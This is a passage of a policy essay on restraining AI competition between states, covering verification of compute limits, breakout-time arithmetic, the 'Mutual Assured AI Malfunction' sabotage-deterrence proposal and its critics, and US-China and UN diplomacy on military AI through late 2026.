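This is an encouragingly small number of chips. But the calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about, and a state that intended to cheat would try to use others. Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore proposed several overlapping checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledged that many of these tools had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

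Even perfect verification might not provide much notice. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and that a state owns a million chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If it stopped obeying the limit, its breakout time would be:

*10²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days*

If better methods cut the operations needed to a sixth, the breakout time would fall to about 5 days without any new chips for inspectors to find. A limit on computing power therefore has to become stricter as methods improve, but amending a treaty may take years. Capping the number of chips a state can use together would lengthen the breakout time, much as the Iran deal did by limiting centrifuges.

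Limits on training would also do little to prevent the false reports and hasty advice that can worsen a crisis, because the models armed forces already have can produce both. Rules about how staff use and check AI are more relevant, but a rival can hardly inspect what happens inside a headquarters.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty, which they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving a rival dominance, and so deter one another from seeking it. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

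Sabotaging a rival's AI project differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. A state that retaliates responds to an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so someone must judge how close the rival is. Suppose that a project needs 10 weeks to gain a decisive lead, that spies discover it after 7, and that leaders need 4 more to approve and carry out an attack. The warning margin is 10 − (7 + 4) = −1 week, so the attack would come a week too late. If they had prepared the attack beforehand and needed only a week, the margin would be 2 weeks. But preparation could involve hiding malware in the rival's data centers, and a rival that found it might conclude that an attack was imminent.

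Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that visibility is a problem for deterrence. Satellites can spot a large data center and its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or running a secret research program. A breakthrough in methods might leave no outward sign. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Its supporters can fairly say that deterrence has never required perfect knowledge. A state may hold back if it thinks its rival will probably find out, and a project with thousands of employees is hard to keep secret.

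That reply is fairly convincing for a huge project that takes years, but less so about where the threshold should lie. One candidate is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people, since progress might then become too fast for anyone to catch up. But companies already use AI for part of their research, and the share can rise gradually. Schelling thought that unspoken limits needed clear distinctions, and outsiders cannot see whether machines do 70% or 95% of a laboratory's work. A threshold that is easier to observe, such as the construction of a very large data center, would come much earlier and cause many false alarms.

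Iran offers some real-world evidence about preventive attacks, though its program was nuclear. Its short breakout time was widely known, and the threat of force did not persuade it to give up enrichment. The strikes then delayed the program by about six months, according to American estimates, and caused inspectors to lose access to the main sites. The Arms Control Association considers the attack premature, since no public evidence showed that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

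Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, but China or the United States could. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the proposal partly on such grounds in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that feared sabotage would also move its computers underground or spread them out, and its rivals might feel pressure to attack before it finished. Schelling and Halperin wanted to remove this incentive to strike early.

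The threat might still be useful if it persuaded states to accept inspections in exchange for safety from attack. But states would have to believe that inspections would protect them, and Iran was attacked while inspectors still had access, which gives them reason to doubt it.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The main agreement between the United States and China on military AI is still the November 2024 statement that people should control decisions about nuclear use. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May. The statement isn't binding, and Shanahan wrote in 2025 that it was not yet clear whether later administrations would follow through. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp saw only "modest progress" among nuclear-armed states.

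Wider commitments are limited. According to Shanahan, an American draft declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States promised human control without mentioning AI. Such a pledge is simple, as Schelling recommended, because either a person or a machine decides, but rivals can't verify it.

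New START, the main remaining nuclear arms control treaty, limited American and Russian long-range forces until it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and inspections had already stopped. The expiry removed the legal limits and left no agreed procedure for resuming inspections if relations improve.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Russia has resisted a binding text, and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

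Even on the faster schedule, the text would not be ready until late 2028, and armed forces will have updated their software many times by then. Rules about specific systems could be out of date before they take effect. A requirement that a commander be able to stop an attack would last longer, especially if it specified how many seconds the commander must have to do so.
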